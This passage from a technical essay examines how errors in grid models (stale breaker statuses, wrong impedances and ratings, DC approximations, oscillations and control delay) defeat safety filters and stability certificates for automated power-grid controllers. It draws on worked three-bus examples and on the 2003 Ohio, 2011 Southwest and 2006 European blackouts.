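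A fourth meter, on the direct line, would read 150 MW. No state of the three-line model fits all four readings. If the meters are equally accurate, the least-squares estimate puts 109 MW on the direct line, still just below the limit. The mismatch is 41 MW at the line meter and 14 MW at buses 1 and 3, so something is clearly wrong, but it is impossible to tell from these mismatches that a breaker status is at fault. Software that handles bad data by discarding the worst-fitting reading would discard the line meter's, the only one that records the overload. The model would then fit the other three readings perfectly again, with 100 MW on the direct line.

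Real estimators have many more meters, but they cannot use all of them. According to PSERC, topology errors go undetected partly because the estimator's model leaves out the detailed layout of substations, so some measurements taken there don't correspond to anything in the model. A later report, PSERC (2005), says that the estimator then computes the condition of a system with the wrong topology, and operators receive inaccurate information.

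The DC calculation in the triangle always has a solution, but a full AC estimator may not converge if the readings and the assumed network disagree badly enough. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes such a case in *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020). Hundreds of devices outside one company's own system repeatedly changed status in its data, which split the modelled network into two isolated areas, and the estimator stopped converging. According to PJM (2020), a grid operator in the eastern United States, the false statuses came from an indexing error on a backup data link, which the company was using because it distrusted the primary one. Rebooting the backup fixed the problem, but nobody found out what had corrupted it.

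It is hard to say how common topology errors are. NERC has analysed 521 control-room software events that companies reported voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019, but that total includes other kinds of events and cannot include errors that nobody noticed.

For an action filter, an estimator that converges on the wrong network is more dangerous than one that fails to converge. Without an estimate, the filter can't certify any action, and the controller can at least hand over to someone else. Convergence on the wrong network gives no such warning. Operators in the American Midwest faced both problems on 14 August 2003.

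### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The blackout of that afternoon began in northern Ohio and affected an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The first lines to fail belonged to FirstEnergy, a local utility. The Midwest Independent System Operator, or MISO, was responsible for monitoring reliability in a wider region that included FirstEnergy. MISO ran a state estimator and used its results in a contingency analysis, which computes what would happen if each important line or generator failed. A joint US-Canadian investigation later reconstructed the sequence of events.

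| Time (EDT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's estimator returns a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch. The Bloomington–Denois Creek 230 kV line is out of service, but the model has it in service. |
| 13:00–13:07 | An analyst has corrected the status and obtains good results from both tools, but forgets to turn the automatic five-minute runs back on. |
| 14:02 | The Stuart–Atlanta 345 kV line in southern Ohio touches a tree and trips. MISO's model keeps it in service. |
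| About 14:40 | Staff discover that the estimator is not running and restart it. It fails to solve. |
| 15:05 | FirstEnergy's Harding–Chamberlin 345 kV line trips. |
| 15:09 | An engineer suspects the Stuart–Atlanta line. A MISO operator replies, mistakenly, that it is in service. |
| 15:29 | The operator telephones the neighbouring coordinator, PJM, to check. |
| 15:32 | FirstEnergy's Hanna–Juniper 345 kV line trips. |
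| 15:41 | With the Stuart–Atlanta status corrected, MISO's contingency analysis solves. In the same minute the Star–South Canton 345 kV line trips for good. |
| 16:04 | MISO's tools are fully back in automatic operation. |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star 345 kV line trips and an uncontrollable cascade begins. |

Investigators simulated the afternoon with and without the Stuart–Atlanta line and found that it had no significant effect on flows or voltages in FirstEnergy's area. The line mattered only because its stale status stopped the estimator from solving, which left MISO unable to monitor lines that did affect the danger. The formula above therefore understates what a stale status can do. Even if losing a line barely changes the flows in the part of the grid that is in trouble, a stale status for that line can prevent the estimator from computing those flows.

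A second MISO tool did produce results, but they were wrong. It monitored selected groups of lines, and its model still included the Harding–Chamberlin line after that line went out of service at 15:05. It therefore did not predict the overload that would follow the loss of Hanna–Juniper, which tripped at 15:32. MISO had received the signal that the breakers at Harding–Chamberlin had opened, but its software had not yet linked those breakers to the line. This is the same error as in the triangle example, but on a real grid. An action filter that took its network from this tool would have treated Harding–Chamberlin as still in service.

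Stale statuses left MISO without a working estimator twice on the day of the blackout, from 12:15 to 13:00 and from about 14:40 to 15:41. In between, the estimator was down because of a forgotten setting. Only the second period of stale statuses overlapped with the failures on FirstEnergy's lines. At 15:05 the grid could still withstand any one of more than 800 possible losses, but not after Harding–Chamberlin went out. A working contingency analysis could have given MISO up to 36 minutes' more warning.

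It is much less clear whether anyone would have used the warning. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed shortly after 14:14, and for over an hour nobody in its control room realised. Its operators ran no contingency analysis of their own, and they discounted telephone calls about lines that had tripped. By about 15:46 the only remaining remedy was to cut off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. The three 345 kV lines failed at 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency ratings because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall, which a model with perfect topology would not have predicted. The investigators sorted the causes into four groups, one of which included MISO's shortage of real-time data. The topology errors removed one of the few chances to stop the blackout, though they did not start it.

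### The Southwest, 8 September 2011

In Ohio, the models contained lines that were no longer in service. Eight years later, operators in the Southwest were using models that omitted or barely represented equipment that was carrying power.

Suppose that in the triangle, the route through bus 2 belongs to a neighbouring company, can carry only 30 MW and is missing from the model. The filter's model contains only the direct line, and the filter allows a transfer of 110 MW. In reality a third of that, about 37 MW, flows through the neighbour's lines and overloads them by 22 per cent. The direct line carries only 73 MW, so the certificate is correct for every line in the model. It does not protect the neighbour's lines because the specification can cover only lines that the model contains.

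FERC and NERC (2012), a joint inquiry by staff of the US federal energy regulator and NERC, describes how something similar cut off about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico within 11 minutes. At 15:27:39 a single 500 kV line from Arizona towards San Diego tripped. The grid should have survived this, as it had two months earlier. Power shifted onto other routes, and about 12 per cent of the line's flow went through the 92 kV network of the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a small utility in between. Two IID transformers in the Coachella Valley jumped from about 83 per cent of their normal rating to 130 per cent. Both tripped within 40 seconds, and the failures spread from there.

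The operators' studies for that day had not predicted this. Of the transmission operators affected, only IID had considered the 92 kV network in its next-day studies. The others had left it out largely because the industry did not count equipment below 100 kV as part of the bulk grid. The operator of the 500 kV line had IID's network in its seasonal model, but did not use that model for its next-day studies.

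IID knew its own network but not its neighbours'. For conditions outside its territory, it used a standard model of a peak summer day. The model showed more than 600 MW of generation running in Mexico that was actually shut down for maintenance, and it put the flow on the 500 kV line at 1,118 MW when the true figure was 1,391 MW. So IID's study did not show that losing the line would overload the transformers enough to trip them. In real time, IID monitored only one or two buses beyond its boundary and represented everything further away as fictitious generators at the ends of the connecting lines. Its operators saw the transformer loading rise sharply but did not know that the 500 kV line was out.

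The strongest evidence that model error mattered is a calculation made afterwards. The regional reliability coordinator had modelled the transformers in its next-day study but had used inaccurate figures for the power that different areas would exchange. When it repeated the study, replacing those figures with the actual exchanges was enough to show the transformers overloading past their tripping point.

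Other causes were unrelated to the network model. The 500 kV line tripped because a technician, distracted while arranging help for a later task, skipped a step in a switching procedure. IID had set its transformers to disconnect at 127 per cent of their normal rating, only a little above the 110 per cent it allowed in an emergency, so its operators had almost no time to respond.

IID also missed a correct warning. Forty-four minutes before the line tripped, its contingency analysis showed that losing one of the two transformers would overload the other past its tripping point, but the operator did not have the display open and the software gave no audible alarm. FERC and NERC think that acting then might have saved both transformers.

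This last failure counts in favour of automation. A filter that reads the contingency analysis at every step does not depend on an operator having the display open, so it would have removed one cause of the blackout. But it would still have used IID's model of the external network, which included 600 MW of generation that was not running. FERC and NERC name weak planning and weak real-time awareness as the two main failings, and a good filter would improve only what operators do with the information they have.

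### Testing a filter inside its own simulator

Published tests of filtered controllers seldom expose the filter to errors like these. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) is a recent example. The experiments use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE, on which Marchesini and colleagues also built their tasks. A learned policy chooses between doing nothing and opening one of the lines. Before each action, a filter simulates the grid one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98 per cent of its limit, the filter vetoes the action and the controller does nothing. Another version uses a two-level policy, in which the upper level selects broader switching goals.

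Malik measured how many steps a 14-bus grid survived, up to a maximum of 200. In normal conditions the average was 164.3 steps without the filter and 187.6 with it. The table gives the results after a forced line outage, averaged over 20 episodes.

| Controller | Steps survived | Average peak line loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 50.35 | 121% | 0 |
| Policy with filter | 158.0 | 114% | 23.6 |
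| Two-level policy with filter | 200.0 | 85% | 0.25 |

These differences are large, at least on the small network. On a larger one, every version survived all 200 steps, including the plain policy without a filter, so the larger test does not show which version is better. Some of the filter's benefit may also come from acting less often, which helped the controllers that Marchesini and colleagues tested.

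The more serious limitation is that the filter and the test environment share one simulator. Malik writes that the filter relies on simulations "using the environment model", and the controller observes the full state of the grid, including its topology. Premise 2 of the safety argument, that the model covers the real grid, is therefore true by construction, except for disturbances that arrive after the check.

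The forced outages do not change this. The paper describes their timing in two ways, at the start of an episode and during it, but either way the filter works with the network as it stands after the outage. Suppose the line between buses 2 and 3 in the triangle is open. If the filter's model includes the outage, it computes 150 MW on the direct line and refuses the transfer, but if the model omits the outage, it computes 100 MW and approves. Malik's experiment covers the first case, which tests whether the policy can find a way to run a weakened grid. It provides no evidence about the second case, which is a topology error.

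The problem extends beyond Malik to the tasks that Marchesini and colleagues designed. Some of these tasks include outages that strike a random line without notice. But the controller observes the status of every line, so although it cannot predict an outage, it sees one once it has happened. To test a filter against topology errors, researchers would have to run the environment on the true network and give the filter a copy with one or more wrong statuses. They could then count how often the filter approves an action that overloads a line. Grid2Op could run this test with its existing physics, but it would need two networks instead of one.

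Even with a perfect model, checking one step ahead does not guarantee safety over a whole episode. Suppose the triangle's transfer is 150 MW, demand at bus 3 is growing by 10 MW per step, and a local generator there needs two steps to start. The filter correctly predicts that if it does nothing, the transfer will be 160 MW at the next step, with 107 MW on the direct line. That is within the line's limit, so the filter approves doing nothing. One step later, it correctly predicts a transfer of 170 MW, with 113 MW on the line, which is over the limit, but the generator can no longer start in time to prevent the overload.

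A guarantee for the whole episode requires a set V of states within limits. From every state in V, some available action must keep the grid in V whatever disturbance comes next. If the grid starts in V and the filter accepts only such actions, the grid stays in V. A one-step check shows only that the next state is within limits, and that state may lie outside V. The controller's fallback must also keep the grid in V, and doing nothing often fails to do so once a line is out. This may be why Malik's filtered policy reached an average peak of 114 per cent after an outage, although the filter's threshold was 98 per cent. As future work, Malik suggests predicting several steps ahead. That would catch the slow generator in the triangle, but a guarantee would still require the last predicted state to lie in V.

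## When the numbers in the model are wrong: impedances, ratings and simplified equations

A grid model can have every switch in the right position and still predict the wrong flows, or compare the right flows with the wrong limits. Its builders can make mistakes when they calculate line impedances, copy them from data sheets or enter ratings, and the equations they choose ignore part of the physics. These errors usually shift flows less than a missing line would, but they can be harder to find. An inspector can see that a switch is open, but can't tell that a reactance is 20 per cent too low just by reading the value.

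### Impedances

In the triangle, the direct line's share of any transfer from bus 1 to bus 3 is

s = x_b / (x_a + x_b),

where x_a is the reactance of the direct line and x_b the total reactance of the route through bus 2. The recorded values of 0.1 and 0.2 give a share of two thirds. Suppose x_b is really 0.3, which is 50 per cent more than recorded. The share is then three quarters, and a 150 MW transfer puts 112.5 MW on the direct line, above its limit of 110. The filter still computes 100 MW and issues its certificate. The wider model that allowed any share from 0.60 to 0.72 would fail as well, because the true share lies outside that range.

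The 10 MW of headroom absorbs smaller errors. The direct line stays within its limit as long as x_b is at most 0.275, which is 37.5 per cent above its recorded value. But this tolerance depends on the action chosen. If projection had set the transfer at 165 MW, any x_b above the recorded value would have overloaded the line.

The predicted flows depend only on the ratio of the two reactances, so they are still correct if every record is too low by the same factor. Errors in opposite directions do the most harm. If x_b is 20 per cent above its record and x_a is 20 per cent below, the direct line again takes three quarters of the transfer and carries 112.5 MW. An engineer who trusted the records only to within 20 per cent would have to assume that share and cap the transfer at 146.7 MW instead of 165 MW.

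Errors of up to 20 per cent in recorded impedances are realistic. In *Online Calibration of Phasor Measurement Unit Using Density-Based Spatial Clustering*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2017), some of whom worked for a Chinese utility, explain that engineers originally calculated the impedances in control-room databases from tower geometry, conductor dimensions and estimates of line length and sag, ignoring the effects of temperature and loading. Wang and colleagues warn that the records can be significantly wrong, although in their experience the errors are generally well within 20 per cent.

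Distribution grids, the local networks that supply homes and businesses, have produced both better and much worse results. At one installation described in *Micro-Synchrophasors for Power Distribution Monitoring, a Technology Review* (2016), line impedances estimated from measurements came within 13 per cent of the utility's model, and transformer impedances within 15 per cent. *Distribution Grid Admittance Estimation with Limited Non-Synchronized Measurements* (2019) compared estimates with data-sheet values on another network and found a difference of about 153 per cent on the worst line. Nobody knew that line's true impedance, so part of the difference may be estimation error. The paper suggests that the equipment on the line may not match the data sheet, or that someone added devices without updating it.

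Measuring every line would still leave errors in the impedances, because the instruments are imperfect. A phasor measurement unit records the voltage and current waves at one end of a line against a common clock, and the line's impedance can be calculated from readings at both ends. For a typical 230 kV system, Wang and colleagues quote a maximum error of 1.2 to 1.5 degrees in the measured voltage angle, nearly all of it from the transformers and cables that feed the unit. When the direct line in the triangle carries 100 MW, the angle across it is only 5.7 degrees. An error of 1.5 degrees at one end would therefore shift the estimated reactance by about 26 per cent, which is more than the likely error in the recorded value.

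Averaging many readings doesn't remove an error that is always in the same direction, but comparing readings at different load levels can, because the same 1.5-degree error shifts the estimate by only 13 per cent when the line carries 200 MW. Wang and colleagues use this variation in load to separate instrument errors from errors in the recorded impedances. Their search covers only impedances within an assumed band around the recorded value, so it would miss larger errors in the records.

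The state estimator can't be relied on to catch this error either. If only the three buses have meters, there would be no mismatch, as with the wrong switch status. If the direct line also has a meter, that meter reads 112.5 MW and the least-squares estimate is 102.3 MW. The largest mismatch is then about 10 MW, which operators could easily blame on the meter. It was 41 MW when the model included a line that was out of service.

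### A gain that is stable only in the model

A wrong reactance can also invalidate a stability proof, and the consequences then grow with time. Consider an inverter that supports the voltage at the end of a feeder, which is a line that supplies customers from a substation. At each step it measures the voltage error eₜ, the difference between the actual and the desired voltage, and changes its reactive power by −keₜ. The number k is the gain. If X is the sensitivity of the voltage to reactive power, the next error is

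eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − kXeₜ = (1 − kX)eₜ.

The error shrinks if 1 − kX lies between −1 and 1, so the rule is stable for any gain k between 0 and 2/X. With X recorded as 0.10, the upper limit is 20, so a gain of 15 is certified as stable. If X is really 0.16, the limit is 12.5 and the same gain is unstable. The table shows how an initial voltage error of 1 per cent changes over time.

| Step | Error in the model (X = 0.10) | Error on the real feeder (X = 0.16) |
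|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00% | +1.00% |
| 1 | −0.50% | −1.40% |
| 2 | +0.25% | +1.96% |
| 3 | −0.13% | −2.74% |
| 4 | +0.06% | +3.84% |
| 5 | −0.03% | −5.38% |

In the model, each correction overshoots by half the previous error, so the voltage settles. On the real feeder, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove, and by the fifth step the voltage is outside the usual band of 5 per cent either side of nominal. The oscillation would grow until the inverter reached its maximum reactive power, and would then persist.

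A margin on the voltage hardly helps here. If the band were 7 per cent wide on each side instead of 5, the voltage would leave it one step later. The margin has to go on the gain, which must stay below 2/X for the largest X that the feeder might have. In this example, such a margin does not slow the correction. If X is 0.10, a gain of 8 leaves 20 per cent of the error after each step, compared with 50 per cent for a gain of 15. If X is 0.16, a gain of 8 leaves 28 per cent.

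The same limit applies to a neural network that replaces the fixed gain with a learned response. If the slope of that response is between 0 and 2/X everywhere, the voltage error shrinks from any starting point. Verification software can prove a bound on the network's slope, but it takes X from the grid model, and on a feeder X is roughly the recorded reactance of everything between the substation and the inverter. The frequency controller described earlier did not have this problem because any response with the right sign was stable whatever the inertia and damping, but that proof assumed a controller that acts continuously and without delay. An inverter that acts in steps has an upper limit on its gain, and a delay between measurement and correction lowers that limit.

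A true X of 0.16 is 60 per cent above the record, well outside the usual range of errors but far below the worst one reported. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) found that a checker approved 24 per cent of unsafe near-limit requests when a line's impedance was 60 per cent above its record, and 42 per cent when a phase label was wrong. A phase label records which of three conductors a device connects to.

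### Ratings

If the true rating of the direct line is 95 MW instead of 110 MW, the certified flow of 100 MW overloads it. The power-flow calculation is correct, but the filter compared its result with the wrong rating.

Measurements taken in normal operation cannot expose a wrong rating. The state estimator does not use ratings, so the error produces no mismatch at any meter. The first evidence may be a conductor sagging too low or a protective relay automatically opening the line because the current is too high.

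The relay matters because engineers partly decide a line's rating. They choose how hot the line may get, for how long, and at what current the relay should disconnect it. Two companies that share a line can choose differently. Before the European disturbance of 4 November 2006, which cut off more than 15 million households, the German transmission operators E.ON Netz and RWE used different settings at their ends of the 380 kV line from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf. The *Final Report* from UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's transmission operators, lists both companies' settings.

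| | E.ON Netz end | RWE end |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal capacity | 2,000 A | 2,000 A |
| Warning | 1,000 A and 2,000 A | 1,795 A |
| Highest accepted current | 2,550 A for up to an hour | 1,995 A |
| Automatic disconnection | 3,000 A | 2,100 A |

The companies agreed on the line's thermal capacity but not on how far the current could exceed it. The line can carry only as much current as the lower disconnection setting allows, because opening either end stops the flow. E.ON said its dispatchers had not known RWE's setting. RWE said it had supplied the figures, most recently in September 2003, and UCTE also records a telephone call on the evening of the incident in which RWE told E.ON about them.

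At 21:38 E.ON began to switch off another line, from Conneforde to Diele, to let a ship pass down the river Ems. This added over 600 MW to the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line. According to later simulations, the loss of either of two further lines would then have taken its current above 2,100 A. E.ON's rules allowed dispatchers to exceed the 2,000 A warning level briefly by up to 25 per cent while they dealt with the problem. A filter that used those figures would have treated 2,300 A as a temporary overload, but RWE's relay would have disconnected the line at once.

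The flow rose further after 22:00. At 22:10 E.ON's staff connected two busbars at Landesbergen. They expected this to reduce the current by about 80 A but had not calculated the effect, and the current rose by 67 A instead. RWE's relay opened the line, other lines tripped in a cascade, and the European grid split into three parts.

According to UCTE, the main causes were E.ON's breach of the N-1 rule and poor coordination between the operators, not the unknown setting. When E.ON planned the switching, it analysed the effect with standard planning data and found no breach of the rule. But it ran no N-1 calculation on the evening itself, either just before it switched off the Conneforde–Diele line or afterwards. The simulations that found the 67 A increase also show that a power-flow model could predict the effect of connecting the busbars, so a filter that computed flows before each action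 might have blocked that step. The filter would still have needed RWE's limit to calculate how close the line was to disconnection.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) measured how quickly a filter's protection disappears as its ratings become too optimistic. The filter checks commands from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, before they reach the grid. For each proposal to open a line, change a generator's output or cut off some demand, it computes a DC power flow and checks that the network stays connected and within its limits. The tests used a simulated 14-bus grid, with a random source in place of the language model. In 500 trials meant to represent an attack, this source made 421 unsafe proposals, and the filter released none.

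Rafy used the same DC model to determine which actions counted as unsafe and which ones to block, and therefore presents the zero as evidence that the software follows its own rule, not as evidence of safety under model error. The accompanying theorem assumes premise 2 of the safety argument, that the model predicts the relevant variables exactly.

Rafy then left the filter's model unchanged and altered the simulated grid. The table gives the share of unsafe actions that the filter approved.

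| Size of error | True ratings below the modelled ones | Random errors in measured loads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 10.24% | 1.94% |
| 10% | 16.85% | 4.02% |
| 20% | 30.09% | 5.63% |

With a 20 per cent error in the ratings, the filter let through almost a third of the unsafe actions. Load errors had much less effect because they were random at each bus and partly cancelled out in the line flows, whereas the modelled ratings were all too high. The filter never blocked a safe action in these tests. With the rating errors it could not have done so, because any action that respects the lower true limits also respects the higher modelled ones.

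The 30 per cent figure depends on how the test ratings were set, so it is not an estimate for real grids. The test network has no suitable ratings, so Rafy set each one at 1.35 times the line's normal flow, with a minimum of 25 MW. When the true ratings are 20 per cent lower, many lines have only 8 per cent to spare in normal conditions, and small changes can overload them. The tests also left out cases in which the grid was over a limit before the action. With more generous ratings, or errors that affected only a few lines, the filter would probably have approved fewer unsafe actions. Reducing all ratings in the filter by 20 per cent would remove this source of error, but in the triangle it would also cut the largest transfer from 165 to 132 MW.

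### Simplified equations

Everyone who uses the DC equations knows that they are inexact, whereas a wrong reactance value can go unnoticed. The error from the DC equations resembles a parameter error that is present in every calculation, but engineers can study it in advance.

*Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (Baker, 2019) proves that no set of generator outputs can satisfy both the DC and AC equations exactly on a grid that is carrying power. Optimal power flow (OPF) is the calculation that finds the cheapest generation within the grid's limits. In the DC version, all the power that enters one end of a line leaves at the other. Adding up the equations for every bus makes the line flows cancel, so total generation equals total load. In the AC version, lines have resistance and turn some of the power into heat, so total generation must exceed total load. The proof rests on mild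 assumptions, mainly that loads are fixed and that at least one line carries power.

Operators can make the totals match by letting one generator cover the losses or by adding fictitious loads to the model. Baker argues that the DC voltages and angles still do not satisfy the AC equations, and a single line shows why. With both voltages at their nominal value and an angle difference of θ, the AC equations give the line a loss of

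2g(1 − cos θ),

where g is positive for any line with resistance. The DC equations give the same line no loss at all, whatever the rest of the grid does.

Baker points out that no dispatch is physically infeasible, because real flows always obey physics. The grid settles into a different state from the planned one, and if generation falls short, some customers may lose power. Premise 2 is therefore false for every safety certificate based on the exact DC equations. The real state is never one of the states the model allows, so the certificate can be useful only if a margin covers the difference.

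In the triangle, losses are a minor part of that difference. If each line has a resistance of 0.01, the direct line loses about 1 MW when it carries 100. Reactive power and low voltage matter more. A line heats up according to its current, which is proportional to

√(P² + Q²) / V,

where P is the active power, Q the reactive power and V the voltage. Suppose the direct line carries 100 MW of active power together with 40 megavars of reactive power, at a voltage of 0.97. Its current is then as high as if it carried 111 MW of active power alone at nominal voltage. If the 110 MW limit stands for a maximum current, the line is overloaded although the DC prediction of 100 MW is exactly right.

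In 5,000 simulated cases on a 14-bus network, Baker also found that the difference in total generation between the two versions grew with the load, so it was largest when the grid had the least spare capacity to absorb it.

System operators therefore adjust DC solutions before they use them. *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow* (Johnson and Shin, 2026) estimates the smallest number of generators that must change their output for a solution to satisfy the AC equations and limits. Across a standard collection of test grids, these generators made up 15.6 per cent of total capacity on average, and the adjusted solutions cost 1.10 per cent more than those found by solving the AC problem directly. Real adjustments may be larger, because the method lets voltages and reactive power change freely. If an operator adjusts a learned controller's action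 in this way after it receives a DC certificate, the certificate does not cover the adjusted action.

Johnson and Shin also tested two convex relaxations, which keep every solution of the AC equations and add others to make the problem easier to solve. A relaxation is therefore a sound over-approximation of the AC model. But its cheapest solution is often one of the added ones, so it still required changes to generators with about 17 per cent of capacity, slightly more than the DC solution did.

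Speed is becoming a weaker reason to accept the DC error. Johnson and Shin cite an AC optimisation with 78,484 buses that takes about 16 seconds on a graphics processor, and a filter's task of checking one proposed action is easier than that. The DC equations are also attractive for verification because they are linear.

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, used the DC equations to produce early worst-case guarantees for neural networks that choose the output of each generator. Each neuron in these networks outputs the larger of zero and its input, which an on/off variable can represent exactly. The DC equations then turn the chosen generation into line flows. Optimisation software can find the demand pattern that causes the largest violation of a limit and prove that no other pattern is worse. This gives an exact answer, whereas passing ranges of values through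 the network gives only loose bounds.

On networks of up to 300 buses, the worst violations were up to ten times as large as those found by testing samples. The worst violations occurred at the edges of the range of demand used for training, and training on a wider range than the guarantee had to cover made them smaller. This is strong evidence against relying on test samples alone.

The guarantee from Venzke and colleagues covers every demand pattern in a specified range for one fixed topology, with line flows computed from the recorded reactances using the DC equations. It limits the size of violations but does not rule them out. It does not account for losses, reactive power, voltage, or errors in the reactances or ratings. In the triangle, the verified controller never ordered more than 163 MW, which kept the direct line just under 109 MW. If the line's true share were three quarters,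 the same order would put 122 MW on it, even though the proof about the neural network would still be correct.

Hou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DistFlow Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Voltage Magnitude Regulation in Distribution Networks*, include an explicit allowance for the error in their equations. Their learned controller adjusts batteries and other flexible equipment to keep voltages between 0.95 and 1.05, and a projection step corrects any action that would break those limits. The projection uses the DistFlow equations, a form of power flow for networks without loops. For a line from bus m to bus n with resistance r and reactance x, they give

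vₘ² − vₙ² = 2(rp + xq) + (r² + x²)i²,

where p and q are the active and reactive power delivered to bus n and i is the current. The projection drops the last term, which comes from losses, to make the problem linear. Since that term is never negative, the simplified model overestimates the voltage at the far end, which is the dangerous direction when the voltage is already low.

To compensate for the linear model's error, Hou and colleagues tighten the voltage limits by a small slack. They compared the linear model with the full equations over a year of data on networks of 18 to 124 nodes, and the largest error was 0.00188. A slack of 0.001 was too small, but 0.002 prevented all violations during training. With 0.002, the controller also broke no voltage limit in 30 unseen test days, while the learned controllers without this projection averaged between 12 and 23 violations. One of those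 controllers had a safety step that used a linear model learned from data instead of the DistFlow equations.

The slack applies the margin rule, but its error bound comes from a year of samples, not from a proof. Hou and colleagues report errors in voltage, while their formulas apply the slack to squared voltage. Near 0.95, a slack of 0.002 in squared voltage allows for an error of only about 0.001 in voltage, which is less than the largest error on each of the four networks. If the software follows the printed formulas, the slack alone cannot explain the absence of violations.

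Even with the units settled, the slack covers only the error from simplifying the equations. According to the paper, accuracy also depends on precise data for the network's parameters and topology, and the simulated network had exactly the impedances that the projection used. On a feeder where the voltage is expected to fall by 0.05 between the substation and the last customer, impedances 13 per cent higher than recorded would lower the voltage at the far end by a further 0.0065, more than three times the slack.

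## When the model leaves out behaviour: oscillations, delays and protection

A filter can have every switch, reactance and rating right, solve the full AC equations, and still approve an action that blacks out the grid. Power flow calculates only the flows and voltages at which the grid would settle after the action, if it settles at all. It does not model changes over time, rotating mass or control loops, nor the relays and inverter software that may disconnect equipment before the grid settles.

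### Between two steady states

Suppose the generator at bus 1 of the triangle abruptly raises its output and a generator at bus 3 lowers its own, so that the transfer rises from 120 to 150 MW. The power flow calculation puts 80 MW on the direct line before the change and 100 MW after it, so the filter approves. But generators are heavy rotating masses, and the lines between them act like springs, so the flow overshoots its new value and oscillates around it. With almost no damping, the first overshoot is nearly as large as the change, and the direct line peaks at close to 120 MW.

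A few seconds at 120 MW would not harm a conductor, which takes minutes to heat up, but a relay can react in a fraction of a second. In 2006 RWE had set its relay on the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line only 5 per cent above the line's thermal capacity. If a similar relay opens the direct line at 115 MW, the line trips on the first swing, before its flow can settle at the 100 MW that the filter certified. The whole 150 MW then moves onto lines rated for 110 MW.

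Engineers describe how quickly a swing dies away by its damping ratio ζ. Each full cycle multiplies the size of the swing by

exp(−2πζ / √(1 − ζ²)).

At a damping ratio of 8 per cent, each swing is about 60 per cent as large as the one before. At zero the swings continue indefinitely, and at a negative ratio they grow, because some part of the system adds energy to each one. Controls that respond late can add this energy. A power-flow model can't distinguish these cases, since all of them may have the same resting point.

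### A proof about the path

A stability certificate does deal with the path. The one-generator proof extends to a whole network, and Cui, Jiang and Zhang used this to design learned frequency controllers for inverters. Their model is the swing equation, which gives each bus i an angle θᵢ and a frequency deviation ωᵢ:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ

Mᵢ dωᵢ/dt = pᵢ − Dᵢωᵢ − uᵢ(ωᵢ) − Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ).

Here Mᵢ is the inertia at the bus, Dᵢ its damping, pᵢ the net power supplied there and uᵢ the learned response. The last term is the power that leaves through the lines, given by the AC power-flow equation with all resistances set to zero and all voltages fixed at their nominal value.

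The Lyapunov function adds the energy of the rotating machines to a kind of spring energy in the lines:

W = Σᵢ ½Mᵢωᵢ² + Σ Bᵢⱼ [cos θ*ᵢⱼ − cos θᵢⱼ − (θᵢⱼ − θ*ᵢⱼ) sin θ*ᵢⱼ].

The second sum runs over the lines, θᵢⱼ is the angle difference across a line, and the star marks its value at rest. Near the resting state W is positive as long as every θ*ᵢⱼ is below 90 degrees. If the grid rests at nominal frequency, differentiating W makes all the line terms cancel and leaves

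dW/dt = −Σᵢ [Dᵢωᵢ² + ωᵢuᵢ(ωᵢ)].

As with one generator, this is never positive if each uᵢ has the same sign as ωᵢ. Because the grid may settle slightly away from nominal frequency, Cui, Jiang and Zhang build a stronger condition into the neural network. Its response is zero at zero deviation and always increases with the deviation.

Like the one-generator proof, this one holds even if the values for inertia and damping are wrong. It also holds if the line reactances are wrong, provided that the grid still has a suitable resting state and starts close enough to it. But the proof can fail if the equations leave out some of the grid's behaviour.

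Resistance is a mild example. If a line has conductance g, the derivative of W gains the term

−g(ωᵢ + ωⱼ)(cos θ*ᵢⱼ − cos θᵢⱼ),

which can be positive. Close to nominal frequency this term can outweigh the damping, because it shrinks in proportion to ω while Dω² shrinks with the square. W may then rise for a while, and the argument no longer proves stability. The grid may well be stable anyway, since resistance on transmission lines is usually small compared with reactance.

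Delay is more dangerous. In the one-generator example, let the natural damping be zero and let the controller respond τ seconds late, so that m dω/dt = −kω(t − τ). Without the delay every positive gain k is stable. With it, the system is stable only if

k < πm / (2τ).

The limit is proportional to the inertia m. Replacing rotating machines with inverters reduces m and therefore lowers the limit, but the certificate stays the same because it holds for every m.

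### One step of delay

The inverter on the feeder shows the effect of delay on a controller that acts in steps. Its model gave a stability limit of 2/X on the gain, and a wrong X made the certified gain of 15 unstable. Now let X be exactly 0.10, as recorded, but let each correction respond to the voltage measured one step earlier. Communication or slow measurement could easily cause this. The voltage error then follows

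eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − kXeₜ₋₁.

Trying a solution of the form eₜ = zᵗ gives the characteristic equation

z² − z + kX = 0,

whose roots are z = (1 ± √(1 − 4kX)) / 2. The error dies away only if both roots have an absolute value below 1. For kX up to 1/4, both are real and lie between 0 and 1. Above that they form a complex pair whose product is kX, so each has absolute value √(kX). The stability limit is therefore kX < 1, or k < 1/X, half the limit without delay.

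With X = 0.10, the true gain limit is 10, and a gain of 15 makes the oscillation grow by an average of about 22 per cent per step. The table starts with a 1 per cent disturbance at step 0, and the voltage is on target before that.

| Step | Error in the model (no delay) | Error on the feeder (one step of delay) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00% | +1.00% |
| 1 | −0.50% | +1.00% |
| 2 | +0.25% | −0.50% |
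| 3 | −0.13% | −2.00% |
| 4 | +0.06% | −1.25% |
| 5 | −0.03% | +1.75% |
| 6 | +0.02% | +3.63% |
| 7 | −0.01% | +1.00% |
| 8 | 0.00% | −4.44% |
| 9 | 0.00% | −5.94% |

Every number in the model is correct, but the voltage leaves the 5 per cent band at step 9.

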